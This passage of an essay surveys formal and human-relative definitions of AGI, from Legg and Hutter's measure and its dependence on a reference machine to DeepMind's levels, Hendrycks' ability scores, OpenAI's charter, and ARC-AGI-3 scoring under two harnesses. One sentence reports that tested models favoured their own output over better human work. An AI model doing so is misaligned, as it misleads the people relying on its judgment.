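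The No Free Lunch theorem (1997) implies that all learning methods perform equally well on average if every possible problem counts the same. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) uses the theorem against any definition of AGI that claims true generality. Legg and Hutter had already replied that the theorem does not apply to their measure, because they do not weight environments equally. They are right, but this means their measure can rank agents only because some environments count for more than others.

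### The reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, and a task that takes one line in one language may take a page in another. Legg and Hutter measure length on a "reference machine", an idealised computer that can run any program, and choosing this machine is much like choosing a programming language.

The choice of machine can change an environment's complexity only by a limited amount. If ten bits of code are enough to make a new machine imitate the old one, switching to the new machine adds at most ten bits to any environment's complexity. Mathematicians therefore treat Kolmogorov complexity as nearly independent of the machine. But in Legg and Hutter's formula, complexity is an exponent, so a difference of ten bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of 1,024.

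Suppose there are only two environments and two agents. On one machine, the environments have complexities of 1 and 3, so their weights are 1/2 and 1/8. On another machine, the complexities are reversed.

| | Reward in environment 1 | Reward in environment 2 | Score with complexities 1 and 3 | Score with complexities 3 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.475 | 0.2125 |
| Agent B | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.325 | 0.55 |

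On the first machine, A scores 1/2 × 0.9 + 1/8 × 0.2 = 0.475 and beats B. On the second, B wins easily, although neither agent behaves differently. A smaller change would also have reversed the result, because A wins whenever environment 1 is simpler by at least one bit, and B wins when the two environments are equally complex.

If A had earned more in both environments, no choice of machine could have put B ahead. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that no agent has this kind of advantage over another across all computable environments. If two agents would act differently at some point, some environment leads them both to that point, then gives one full reward for ever and the other nothing.

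Legg and Hutter acknowledged, on the same page as their claim to objectivity, that changing the machine could change the ranking, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents. Jan Leike and Hutter later showed how large it could be. For any rule of behaviour that a computer could follow, such as "do nothing", they constructed a machine that gives enormous weight to one environment. This environment behaves normally until the agent breaks the rule, and then gives no further reward. On such a machine, an agent that does nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. On another machine, AIXI scores almost zero because nearly all the weight goes to an environment in which its first move forfeits all later reward.

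Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective". "Relative" would be more accurate, because opinion no longer affects the score once someone has chosen a machine. But whoever chooses the machine can give almost any agent a very high score.

### Natural machines and reasonable ones

Nobody would choose a machine like these in good faith, so an obvious reply is to look for a natural one. Markus Müller tried to find neutral weights for the machines, based on how easily they can simulate one another, but no stable set of weights exists. Another reply is to accept only machines that can simulate some standard machine with a short program, and that the standard machine can simulate with an equally short one. Leike and Hutter object that people would then have to agree on the standard machine. The restriction also might not exclude much. For example, a machine can be rigged so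 that AIXI follows an arbitrary rule as long as it expects at least a thousandth of the maximum reward. By Leike and Hutter's bound, about ten extra bits are enough for this rigged machine to simulate the ordinary one.

A better reply is that reasonable choices of machine may produce similar rankings. Legg and Hutter found that natural choices of machine made little difference to how their simple agents ranked. Leike and Hutter's proofs do not refute this, because they show only that some machines reverse a ranking. If two AI systems came out in the same order in twenty independently designed languages, it would be unreasonable to dismiss the result because someone could design a twenty-first to reverse it. However, rankings are least likely to agree for systems with uneven abilities, like A and B, which are the systems people argue about.

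Even if everyone agreed on the machine, a critic could reject the preference for simplicity. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to define intelligence by the quality of decisions in many environments, but does not accept Occam's razor as the reason for the weights given to those environments.

### From the definition to a test

The definition is also hard to apply in practice because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. Legg and Hutter compare it to the mathematical definition of a random sequence, which makes clear what statisticians are looking for even though they can check a sequence for many patterns but not all. Testers could similarly generate environments at random and weight the results by program length. They could also replace Kolmogorov complexity with a computable measure that takes running time into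 account. Legg later developed an approximation with Joel Veness, and in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) they acknowledge that building a practical test from the definition is not straightforward.

José Hernández-Orallo had already built a simpler test, the C-Test, from letter series of measured complexity. For example, the series "a, d, g, j" has complexity 9, and the next letter is m. Each series has one explanation that is clearly simpler than the others, which makes the choice of machine less important. This is a sensible workaround, but Legg and Hutter point out that test-takers only have to spot patterns and never have to act.

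The Anytime Universal Intelligence Test also requires the test-taker to act. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe designed it in *Measuring universal intelligence* (2010) so that the examiner can stop it at any moment and get an estimate of intelligence, which becomes more accurate the longer the test runs. *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011) describes an early version for comparing AI algorithms with people.

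Hernández-Orallo and Dowe leave out environments that behave at random and those in which the agent can "die", to save time. Leaving out the fatal ones also blocks the methods Leike and Hutter used to make "do nothing" rank higher and AIXI perform badly, since both depend on punishment that never ends. But many people would count avoiding irreversible mistakes as part of intelligence, so this exclusion is also a substantive choice. Excluding fatal environments does not help with A and B, whose ranking can flip without them.

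### Bennett's attempt to do without the machine

Michael Timothy Bennett, of the Australian National University, thinks the reference machine reflects a deeper mistake, which is to credit software alone with intelligence. In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, Bennett (2023) argues that researchers who do this are repeating Descartes' separation of mind from body. Software does nothing until hardware runs it, and the result depends on both. For example, the command "turn left" sends a robot to the right if somebody has crossed its motor wires. Bennett treats the agent, its body and its surroundings as one system.

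Bennett also replaces simplicity with what he calls weakness. Among the policies that give the right results on known examples, a learner should choose the one that rules out the fewest other possibilities. If all tasks are equally likely, this policy has the best chance of working on a new one. He reports that in experiments with binary arithmetic, choosing the weakest policy rather than the simplest improved the rate of generalisation by 110 to 500%.

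He defends equal weights by arguing that any others would imply that the environment prefers some goals. But what counts as a separate task depends on what he calls a vocabulary, roughly the set of facts that a system can register or bring about. Changing the vocabulary therefore changes the list of tasks to treat as equally likely. His upper bound on intelligence assumes the best possible vocabulary, which he admits no real system could have.

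*What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (Bennett, 2025) defines one system as more adaptable than another if it can complete every task the other can and at least one more. This comparison does not require weighting the tasks, but it cannot rank two systems when each can do something the other cannot. Bennett requires an AGI to adapt at least as generally as a human scientist, so his definition of AGI still depends on people.

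### Chollet's definition and why it refers to people

François Chollet, whose definition underlies the ARC-AGI benchmarks, thinks that trying to leave people out of a definition of intelligence is a mistake. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he starts from the fact that developers can give a program skill at a task through extensive training. OpenAI trained a program on 45,000 years of play at the video game Dota 2, and it beat top players. When the company opened it to the public, players who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days.

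Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Measuring it requires accounting for the system's priors (what it knew at the start), its experience (how much it practised), and how hard it was to generalise from that practice to new situations. If two programs start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at an unfamiliar card game, one after 20 hands and the other after 20,000, the first is more intelligent by this definition. The comparison would be unfair if the first program's developers had built in a strategy for the game.

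*On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) summarises Chollet's definition as the speed of learning divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure it required, and adds that these quantities can be measured in different ways. Chollet uses the same branch of mathematics as Legg and Hutter and, like them, assumes a fixed reference machine.

He sets several parts of the standard by reference to people:

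- The scope is the range of tasks that matter to humans. He calls the value of one scope over another "entirely subjective".
- The permitted priors should match what people are born with. He takes them from a theory in developmental psychology called Core Knowledge, which lists basic ideas about objects, agents with goals, small numbers, and simple geometry. A fair test therefore cannot rely on language, or even on arrows.
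- The level to reach is human efficiency within that scope.

Chollet accepts that psychologists have not established the exact list of innate priors, and he wants the test to change as they learn more. Such changes would not be made to suit a particular result, but a system that passed one version of the test might fail the next.

His main argument for a human frame of reference is that human intelligence is itself specialised. People are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but when they have to find the longest route, they do worse than a very simple computational rule. He compares general intelligence to physical fitness. An athlete can run, swim and climb, but would not survive long on Venus. He argues that if even human intelligence is tied to certain kinds of task, any measure of intelligence has to specify a scope, and that human tasks are the only scope researchers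 can currently study meaningfully.

The No Free Lunch theorem supports only part of this argument. It shows that a useful measure has to favour some tasks, but those tasks need not be human ones, and Legg and Hutter favour simple environments instead. Chollet makes a stronger, practical point that people would not care about a system whose abilities had nothing in common with their own, or even recognise it as intelligent. That is a good reason to use a human standard for AGI, but it depends on what people want to know, which no theorem could establish.

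The two definitions can also give opposite verdicts on the same machine. An impossibly large table that held the right response to every situation would get a very high score on Legg and Hutter's measure, and they say they would not care how it worked. Chollet would deny that it was intelligent at all, because somebody else had found the answers. This is an extreme version of the dispute over whether it matters that language models have read so much of the internet. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, takes the middle position that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but probably not the whole of it.

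### What is left to choose

Recent proposals make more of the choices explicit. *The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) defines AGI only relative to a family of tasks, a probability for each task, a way of scoring performance, and a budget of time, memory and other resources. Under this definition, a claim that a system is AGI is "undefined" rather than false if it doesn't specify these things, which describes Brockman's announcement well.

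Majumdar also proves that no computer program could examine every possible system and always decide correctly whether it is AGI. This matters less than it might seem, because people can still estimate how often a particular system succeeds by testing it on a sample of tasks. His warning about small changes to the tasks is more serious. If only a few tasks in a hundred change, the average score cannot move far, but a slight rewording of every question could expose failures that the original test missed.

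*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) replaces the ordinary average of a system's ability scores with a family of averages, in which an exponent controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. A system that scores 0.9 and 0.1 on two abilities has an ordinary average of 0.50, which puts it ahead of a system that scores 0.45 on both. The geometric average, which penalizes weaknesses more, puts the uneven system behind, by 0.30 to 0.45. The paper combines the results for many exponents into a single score, but someone still has to choose the range of exponents.

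Under a mathematical definition, two people who have agreed on the machine, the tasks and the weights can disagree about a score only if one of them has made a mistake, and neither can change the meaning of "general" after seeing the result. The definition can also help them find the source of a disagreement. For example, someone who thinks the giant table is intelligent and someone who doesn't can discover that they differ over whether learning matters, and stop arguing about test results.

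But they still have to make those choices, and nobody has yet derived the choices from mathematics alone. For the measurement view to succeed through formal definitions, someone would have to find a natural reference machine or show that all reasonable ones give the same results for the systems in question. Until then, these definitions fit the conventional view better.

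## Definitions that compare machines with people

Shane Legg co-wrote the best-known definition of intelligence that does not refer to people. He later co-wrote two frameworks with colleagues at Google DeepMind, in 2023 and 2026, that measure machines against people. Comparing machines with people avoids the need to choose a reference machine, and "writes better than half of all fluent adults" is easier for most readers to understand than a weighted sum over computable environments. But it requires choosing which people and tasks to use, and deciding whether a machine can qualify as generally intelligent if it is far ahead of people at some tasks and far behind at others.

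### DeepMind's levels of AGI

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) proposes replacing the yes-or-no question of whether a system is AGI with a scale, much as engineers grade self-driving cars by how much of the driving they automate. The scale rates a system on performance (how well it does a task compared with people) and generality (how wide a range of tasks it does that well).

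| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
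| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold | None |

Morris and colleagues give a general system the highest level it reaches on most cognitive tasks. They classed ChatGPT as Emerging AGI because in 2023 it did most tasks, including mathematics, at the Emerging level, although it wrote short essays at the Competent level. They require abilities such as learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help, but not a body or consciousness. A system counts once it can do the tasks, even if the law or public opinion stops anyone from using it for them.

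The scale can clear up some disputes in which people disagree about whether a model is AGI but agree about what it can do. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig said that the language models of 2023 were already AGI. Morris and colleagues place that claim at the Emerging level. They agree that generality is essential, but reply that a model which writes code or does arithmetic unreliably is not yet general enough. They place the threshold in OpenAI's charter much higher, at Virtuoso.

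However, nobody can assign a level without a list of tasks, and Morris and colleagues did not supply one. They also did not specify what share of the tasks a system must master or whether any are compulsory. They expected the share to be very high but below 100%, because people have gaps too. They also offer two rules of thumb that can conflict. A system that passes most of the benchmark at a given level can be assumed to have that level of generality, but finding tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot shows that it does not. A system that passes 95% of the tasks but cannot count the chairs in a photograph is AGI by the first rule but not by the second. Walsh, who expects to find things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot, is relying on something like the second rule.

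Morris and colleagues also want a "living" benchmark to which testers keep adding tasks. This makes sense, because developers can train a model on any list that stays the same. The tasks therefore cannot be fixed in advance, although the procedure for choosing new ones could be.

According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel object that the framework treats generality as all or nothing, and they propose five degrees of it. This would help classify a system that can do all the work of a law office and nothing else, which fits neither column of the table well, but it would also create four boundaries to dispute instead of one.

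### Ten faculties and a sample of adults

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, including Morris and Legg, published the later framework in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026). It specifies much of what the levels left out. It divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking), and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones.

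Under this procedure, testers first give the system many tasks for each faculty. They keep the tasks secret so that developers cannot train on them, and an independent party audits the tasks. A large sample of people then does the same tasks under the same conditions and with the same tools. Finally, the testers calculate the percentage of people the system beats on each faculty, which gives a profile of ten percentiles.

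Burnell and colleagues do not name a profile that would count as AGI. They say that a system below the human median on any of the ten faculties will probably struggle with some real-world tasks, and that one above the median on all ten will probably do well in many settings. Even a system at the 99th percentile on all of them would need further scrutiny before anyone drew conclusions.

Being above the median on all ten faculties is a demanding standard. Half of all people are above the median on any one faculty, so if the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above it on all ten. The true share is larger because the faculties are related, as Spearman found. But even if every pair had a correlation of 0.5 and the scores followed normal curves, it would be only one in eleven. A system that narrowly missed this standard could still have a better profile than most of the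 people in the sample. The standard is stricter than what "as intelligent as a typical person" usually means, though someone who wants a machine that can stand in for a typical person in any role might reasonably ask for it.

The two frameworks also compare machines with different groups of people. Morris and colleagues use adults who have the relevant skill, so they would compare a machine's English prose only with that of people fluent in English. Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, roughly a high-school diploma, because real-world work draws on abilities that schooling develops.

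Suppose a model programs better than 30% of programmers, and 50 people in a sample of 1,000 can program. Compared with skilled adults, the model is at the 30th percentile and falls short of Competent. Compared with the whole sample, the same model beats 15 programmers and all 950 people who can't program, which puts it at about the 97th percentile. The gap between the two percentiles will be largest for specialised skills, which developers like to advertise, and smallest for things nearly every adult can do, such as recognising a friend's voice.

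So far, Burnell and colleagues have published profiles only for three imaginary systems. They think existing benchmarks are too public for this purpose and have large gaps in their coverage of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and they are working with academic researchers on new ones.

### Ten abilities from human intelligence tests

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) set a pass mark in *A Definition of AGI*. They define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To turn this into a test, they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of statistical work on how people's scores on different tests correlate. The theory divides broad human abilities, such as visual processing, into narrow ones, such as mentally rotating a shape. Most major intelligence tests for individuals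 now follow it to some extent.

Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities, gave each ten points, and defined AGI as a system with all 100 points. They published scores for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
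| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

These scores are out of date, since both models are older than Astra. The website where Hendrycks and colleagues present the definition lists scores for the same two models.

Both models scored zero for long-term memory storage, which means that neither could learn something on Monday and still know it on Friday. Developers work around this by giving a model a very long text to read before it answers, or letting it search a database. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and think they make systems look more general than they are. This is debatable, since people also use diaries to supplement their memory. However, the definition requires a system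 to retain procedures as well as facts, and a diary does not give its owner a skill such as riding a bicycle.

Under this definition, GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics, so a model that proved the Riemann hypothesis would gain no points. ARC-type puzzles fall under on-the-spot reasoning, where GPT-5 had seven points out of ten. Even if a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 earned all ten, GPT-5's total would have risen only from 57 to 60. The results that impressed people most in 2026 add little to the score because they come from areas where machines were already strong. That is reasonable for a definition that measures breadth, but it would surprise people who judged progress by the September announcements.

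Aguilera Briones credits the definition with using a list of abilities that psychologists drew up for other reasons, because nobody can quietly shorten the list to suit a favoured system. Hendrycks and colleagues chose the tasks and weights themselves, and they admit that other weights could be reasonable. They also describe the tasks in words and let anyone grade them, so two graders may reach different totals, and readers have to judge whose grading is sensible. Aguilera Briones also finds it unclear whether a system may wait for someone to prompt it at every step.

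"Well-educated adult" is also ambiguous. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that 100% represents a highly proficient person who has mastered everything tested, not just someone with a college degree. Many graduates, for example, cannot do calculus or keep a beat.

### Whether strengths can make up for weaknesses

A total score of 57 suggests that a system is a little over halfway to AGI, but only if ten points for mathematics can make up for none in memory. Reynolds (2025) asks in *From Checklists to Clusters* whether a system that retains nothing between sessions can be called generally intelligent, however many points it scores for speed.

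Ten scores can also be combined by taking their geometric mean or their minimum. The geometric mean multiplies the scores and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the result zero. The minimum is the score of the weakest ability. The table shows GPT-5's scores as percentages, first as published and then with one point added for memory storage.

| Rule | GPT-5 as published | With 1 point out of 10 for memory storage |
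|---|---|---|
| Average | 57 | 58 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 49 |
| Minimum | 0 | 10 |

One point for memory hardly matters under the first rule, but it takes the model from zero to almost halfway under the second. Someone who wanted to report rapid progress, or none, could choose the rule that gave that result.

Fares Fourati, in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, uses a total of 58 for GPT-5 and gives it a geometric mean of 16 instead of 0. The mean differs mainly because Fourati replaces every zero with a millionth of full marks, so that a single zero does not reduce the whole mean to zero. With a thousandth the mean would be about 31, and with a billionth about 8, so the result depends at least as much on the size of the substitute as on anything about GPT-5. Fourati's combined score, which averages the results of many rules from lenient to strict, is 24 for GPT-5 and 7 for GPT-4. It is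 less erratic than the geometric mean but depends on the same substitute.

The same problem arises within the broad abilities. GPT-5 scores seven points for on-the-spot reasoning, with full marks for deduction and none for adaptation (working out an unstated rule from feedback). Its six points for hearing come from recognising and producing speech, with none for rhythm or musical judgement. If a zero in any narrow ability reduced the broad ability containing it to zero, seven of GPT-5's ten scores would be zero. A rule against offsetting weaknesses with strengths therefore gives a definite answer only once someone has decided how finely to divide mental abilities.

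Fourati argues for strictness by pointing out that human abilities depend on one another, and that a complex machine is limited by its weakest part. Hendrycks and colleagues make a similar comparison with an engine. This is a good argument about memory, but it works badly as a general rule because it gives absurd results when applied to people. Someone deaf from birth would lose most of the points for hearing, and nobody thinks this makes them less generally intelligent.

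Even a weakness in memory is hard to judge. After an operation for epilepsy in 1953, Henry Molaison could form almost no lasting memories of new facts or events, but he still scored above average on an IQ test. He was plainly intelligent, yet he could not have held most jobs. If his case is a guide, a score of zero for memory storage is a serious problem for an employer who wants a machine to replace a worker, but weaker evidence for a psychologist who wants to know whether the machine can think. No method of averaging captures this difference, because how much a weakness matters depends on the ability and on the purpose of the verdict. Hendrycks and colleagues come close to conceding this when they warn that their total score could mislead and recommend publishing the full profile of scores with it.

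### The charter and paid work

OpenAI's charter defines AGI by success at "most economically valuable work". 吴 (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, identifies three conditions in this definition: the system must cover a wide range of work, do it better than people, and do it largely on its own. The definition does not require consciousness, feelings or humanlike thinking.

A definition based on work is appealing because work has prices. But *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that OpenAI's charter leaves open which tasks qualify and what "most" means. Suppose that a system outperforms people in 60% of occupations, and that those occupations pay 35% of all wages. The system does most work if work is measured by number of occupations, but not if it is measured by wages. It is also unclear whether physical work counts. Morris and colleagues note that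 OpenAI closed its robotics research division in 2021, and infer that it probably did not mean to include physical labour, although the charter's wording does not exclude it.

Machines also change prices. Once software translates contracts for almost nothing, clients pay little for translation, and it shrinks as a share of economically valuable work. People move into work that machines do badly, which becomes the valuable part. A system could therefore keep improving for years without ever outperforming people at "most" economically valuable work. Using the jobs and wages of a particular year would prevent this, but the charter does not name one.

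Some critics think economic value is the wrong thing to measure. Morris and colleagues observe that emotional intelligence may have no clear price, and that a capable system earns nothing until somebody deploys it. Hendrycks and colleagues add that the iPhone generates billions of dollars without being intelligent. The iPhone example counts against defining AGI by revenue but not against the charter's definition, because an iPhone does not outperform people at most work.

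The best recent evidence on these definitions comes from Epoch AI, which tested six models on tasks drawn from its own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch reported that none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. Graded by hand against that standard, GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor of the September model, averaged 65%, 17 points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a serious fault in a system that is supposed to work without supervision.

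These were the tasks of one research group, so performance on them is weak evidence about nursing or accountancy. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre, but none of the machines reached the level of permanent staff. Whether any machine passed on that task therefore depends on whether "humans" in the charter means contractors or permanent staff.

Three days after Epoch published its results, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The next day, the community behind Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). In Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove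 the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), Alpöge describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Generations of mathematicians had failed to solve this problem, and it is hard to imagine stronger evidence of intellectual power. Yet the proof barely bears on the charter, because proving famous conjectures is a tiny share of paid work. Someone who finds that conclusion ridiculous probably cares about a different quantity from the one in the charter.

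### GPT-6 Astra under several definitions

A week after GPT-6 Astra launched in September, the AGI Society assessed it against many of the tests that researchers have proposed. Its main difficulty was that much of the evidence was missing. The society could offer only evidence from earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game and for the Lovelace test, in which a system has to create something that its designers cannot explain from its design. It noted that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some other proposed dimensions of intelligence. Wozniak's coffee test would need a robot as well as a model.

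The table sets out what people have published about GPT-6 Astra under the main definitions.

| Definition | People it is compared with | Published result for GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig (2023) | No particular group | Met, since they thought weaker models were already general enough |
| Morris and colleagues, Competent AGI | Adults with the relevant skill | No verdict possible without a list of tasks |
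| Burnell and colleagues | Adults with an upper secondary education | None; the paper profiles only imaginary systems |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | A well-educated adult | None; the paper scores only GPT-4 and GPT-5 |
| OpenAI's charter | People who do the work | Not shown, according to Bauschard |
| Turing's imitation game | People in conversation | Test not run on Astra itself |

The scores that OpenAI did publish are hard to fit into this table. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says the model handles the most demanding professional work with "unmatched speed, accuracy, and judgment". Astra scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a test of complex professional tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which resembles office procedures. 吴 concludes that Astra rivals or beats people when the rules are clear and someone can check the answer, but still fails often when the work is long and the goal vague. This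 seems right about the failures, but a score of 41.4% cannot show whether the model outperforms people unless people have done the same tasks. People have been tested on ARC-AGI-3, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that on 96% of the levels, Astra used fewer actions than the median person tested.

In August 2025, the consultancy Forrester defined AGI as software that pursues goals autonomously across domains by learning new skills, collaborating, and building its own tools. It later concluded in *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* that Astra qualifies as AGI at the lowest of its four stages. Forrester counted Astra's writing of its own software libraries while playing unfamiliar games as building tools. It also credited Astra with learning, although what Astra learns disappears when the session ends.

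Hendrycks and colleagues would give learning of that kind no points for long-term storage. They and Forrester could agree about everything Astra did and still disagree about whether it had learned in the sense that matters. Forrester's first stage also requires only that a system be effective in a specific domain under close supervision. This seems hard to reconcile with Forrester's own definition, which requires autonomy across domains. Morris and colleagues would probably call such a system narrow.

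### The case that the evidence already suffices

Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks think the demands have become unreasonable. Their Nature comment of February 2026, seven months before Astra, starts from a common informal definition of artificial general intelligence as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can. They point out that no single person can do all of them. Marie Curie was not an expert on everything, yet nobody concludes that she lacked general intelligence. They argue that a machine should therefore not have to be perfect, universal, humanlike or superhuman. People credit one another with general intelligence after seeing a reasonable range of achievements. By the time of the comment, language models had earned gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, solved problems from doctoral examinations and helped professionals write software.

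A definition of human-level intelligence is flawed if it excludes most people. This is a strong argument against standards that combine the best abilities of different people. It applies to the Virtuoso level, which requires 99th-percentile performance on most tasks, and to the 100% mark set by Hendrycks and colleagues, which few adults would reach.

The argument is weaker against a standard that requires only abilities nearly everybody has. People differ enormously in what they know, but almost all of them can remember last week and recognize when a task is beyond them. A model that stores no new memories lacks something more basic than the expertise Curie lacked, and the fact that nobody is an expert on everything does not excuse it. Burnell and colleagues took this position a month after the Nature comment. They hold that a system that lags behind people in even one of the ten faculties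 they list cannot match the generality of human intelligence. Morris and colleagues had made a related reply to Agüera y Arcas and Norvig in 2023, insisting on reliability as well as range.

Reliability is still a problem. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the launch, reports that GPT-6 can work independently for 12 hours at a 50% success rate, but for only 70 minutes at 80%. Chen and his co-authors could answer that people make mistakes too. Whether that answer is good enough depends on how often people fail at the same work, which testers can measure.

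Henry Molaison, who could not form new memories after brain surgery, is the best evidence for the view that general intelligence does not require this ability. If he kept his general intelligence, then a faculty that nearly everybody has may not be essential to it. But he had learned a great deal in the ordinary way before his operation, and it is not clear that his case applies to a machine that could never learn that way.

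### Several quantities under one name

Huxiu argues that this disagreement itself proves AGI has not arrived, because a machine that had really crossed the threshold would have ended it. But people who define AGI differently can keep disagreeing whatever the results are. Someone who asks only for generality and someone who asks for the 99th percentile at most tasks will disagree about every system that meets the first standard but not the second, however well they measure it.

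The disagreement does not refute the measurement view either. A nurse can measure height and weight accurately even though the tallest patient may not be the heaviest. Similarly, one machine could do the largest share of paid work better than people while another beats the median adult in the most faculties, and a careful tester could still measure both quantities. Asking which machine is the real AGI would then be like asking which patient is the biggest without saying whether that means tallest or heaviest.

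The measurement view needs more than this because it treats general intelligence as one property. Its supporters would have to show that the different measures capture the same property, for example by showing that a system's profile across the ten faculties predicts how much paid work it can do. Burnell and colleagues have theoretical reasons to expect a link between their faculties and real-world performance, but they accept that researchers have yet to demonstrate it.

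## How a benchmark score becomes evidence

Greg Brockman's case for the AGI era cited GPT-6 Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3. The model scored 99.9% or 62.7%, depending on the software that connected it to the test. To treat either score as evidence of general intelligence, a reader has to trust the tasks, scoring rule and test conditions, and assume that skill at these tasks reflects broader ability.

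### The games and the scoring rule

The unfamiliar environments of ARC-AGI-3 are small video games. On each turn the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press one of up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player isn't told what the keys do or what counts as winning. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026) says in *ARC-AGI-3* that its designers left out words, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", and tried to make each game unlike the others and unlike existing video games. Each game's first level introduces the basics, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The foundation published 25 games and keeps 110 hidden, half for testing companies' models and half for its annual competition.

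To check that people could play the games, the foundation paid 486 members of the public to try 414 candidate games. A game qualified only if at least two of the ten people who tried it finished every level. When the foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that every game met this standard, which does not show that a typical person could solve them all.

Finishing a game is not enough for a full score, because the foundation wants to measure how efficiently a player learns. For each level a machine completes, it compares the machine's number of moves, a, with a human baseline, h:

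S = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

The baseline is roughly the median number of moves among the people who finished that level, all playing the game for the first time. If it is 10, a machine that takes 10 moves scores 100%, one that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. The cap stops a single lucky shortcut from distorting the result. (The foundation prints the formula with the square outside the cap, which would allow 132%, but gives 115% as the maximum for a level.)

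Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weight w rises from 1 for the first level to 5 for the last, and the score for the game is:

E = min(Σ wS / Σ w, Σ w of completed levels / Σ w)

A machine cannot make up for unfinished levels by being very efficient on a few others, because of the second term. Suppose it matches the baseline on the first three levels, takes twice as many moves on the fourth and fails the fifth. It scores (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25) / 15, or about 47%. The total score is the average over all the games.

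Very different performances can therefore get the same total. A machine would score about 63% if it finished every level with 26% more moves than the baseline. It could also score 63% by matching people on most of the games and getting nowhere with the rest. Only moves count against the score, so a machine can reason for any length of time between them.

A full score is harder to get than "human level" suggests, because the baseline for each level excludes people who gave up on it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from published records of human play that the average tester would have scored 48%. That estimate is for the public games, so it isn't strictly comparable with Astra's score on hidden ones, but it suggests that even 62.7% may be better than most people would do. Astra also used fewer moves than the median person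 on 96% of levels, which is more impressive because that median includes only people who finished the level.

### Two scores for one model

To play a game, a language model needs software that testers call a harness, which shows it each new grid, passes on its moves and determines how much of its earlier play it can remember. ARC Prize ran Astra with two harnesses. The standard one works the same way for every company's model, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other, the provider adapter, uses OpenAI's software to preserve the model's private reasoning between moves and to summarise the record when it gets long.

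ARC Prize also varied how much reasoning the model could do. These are its results at the four highest settings.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
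| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |

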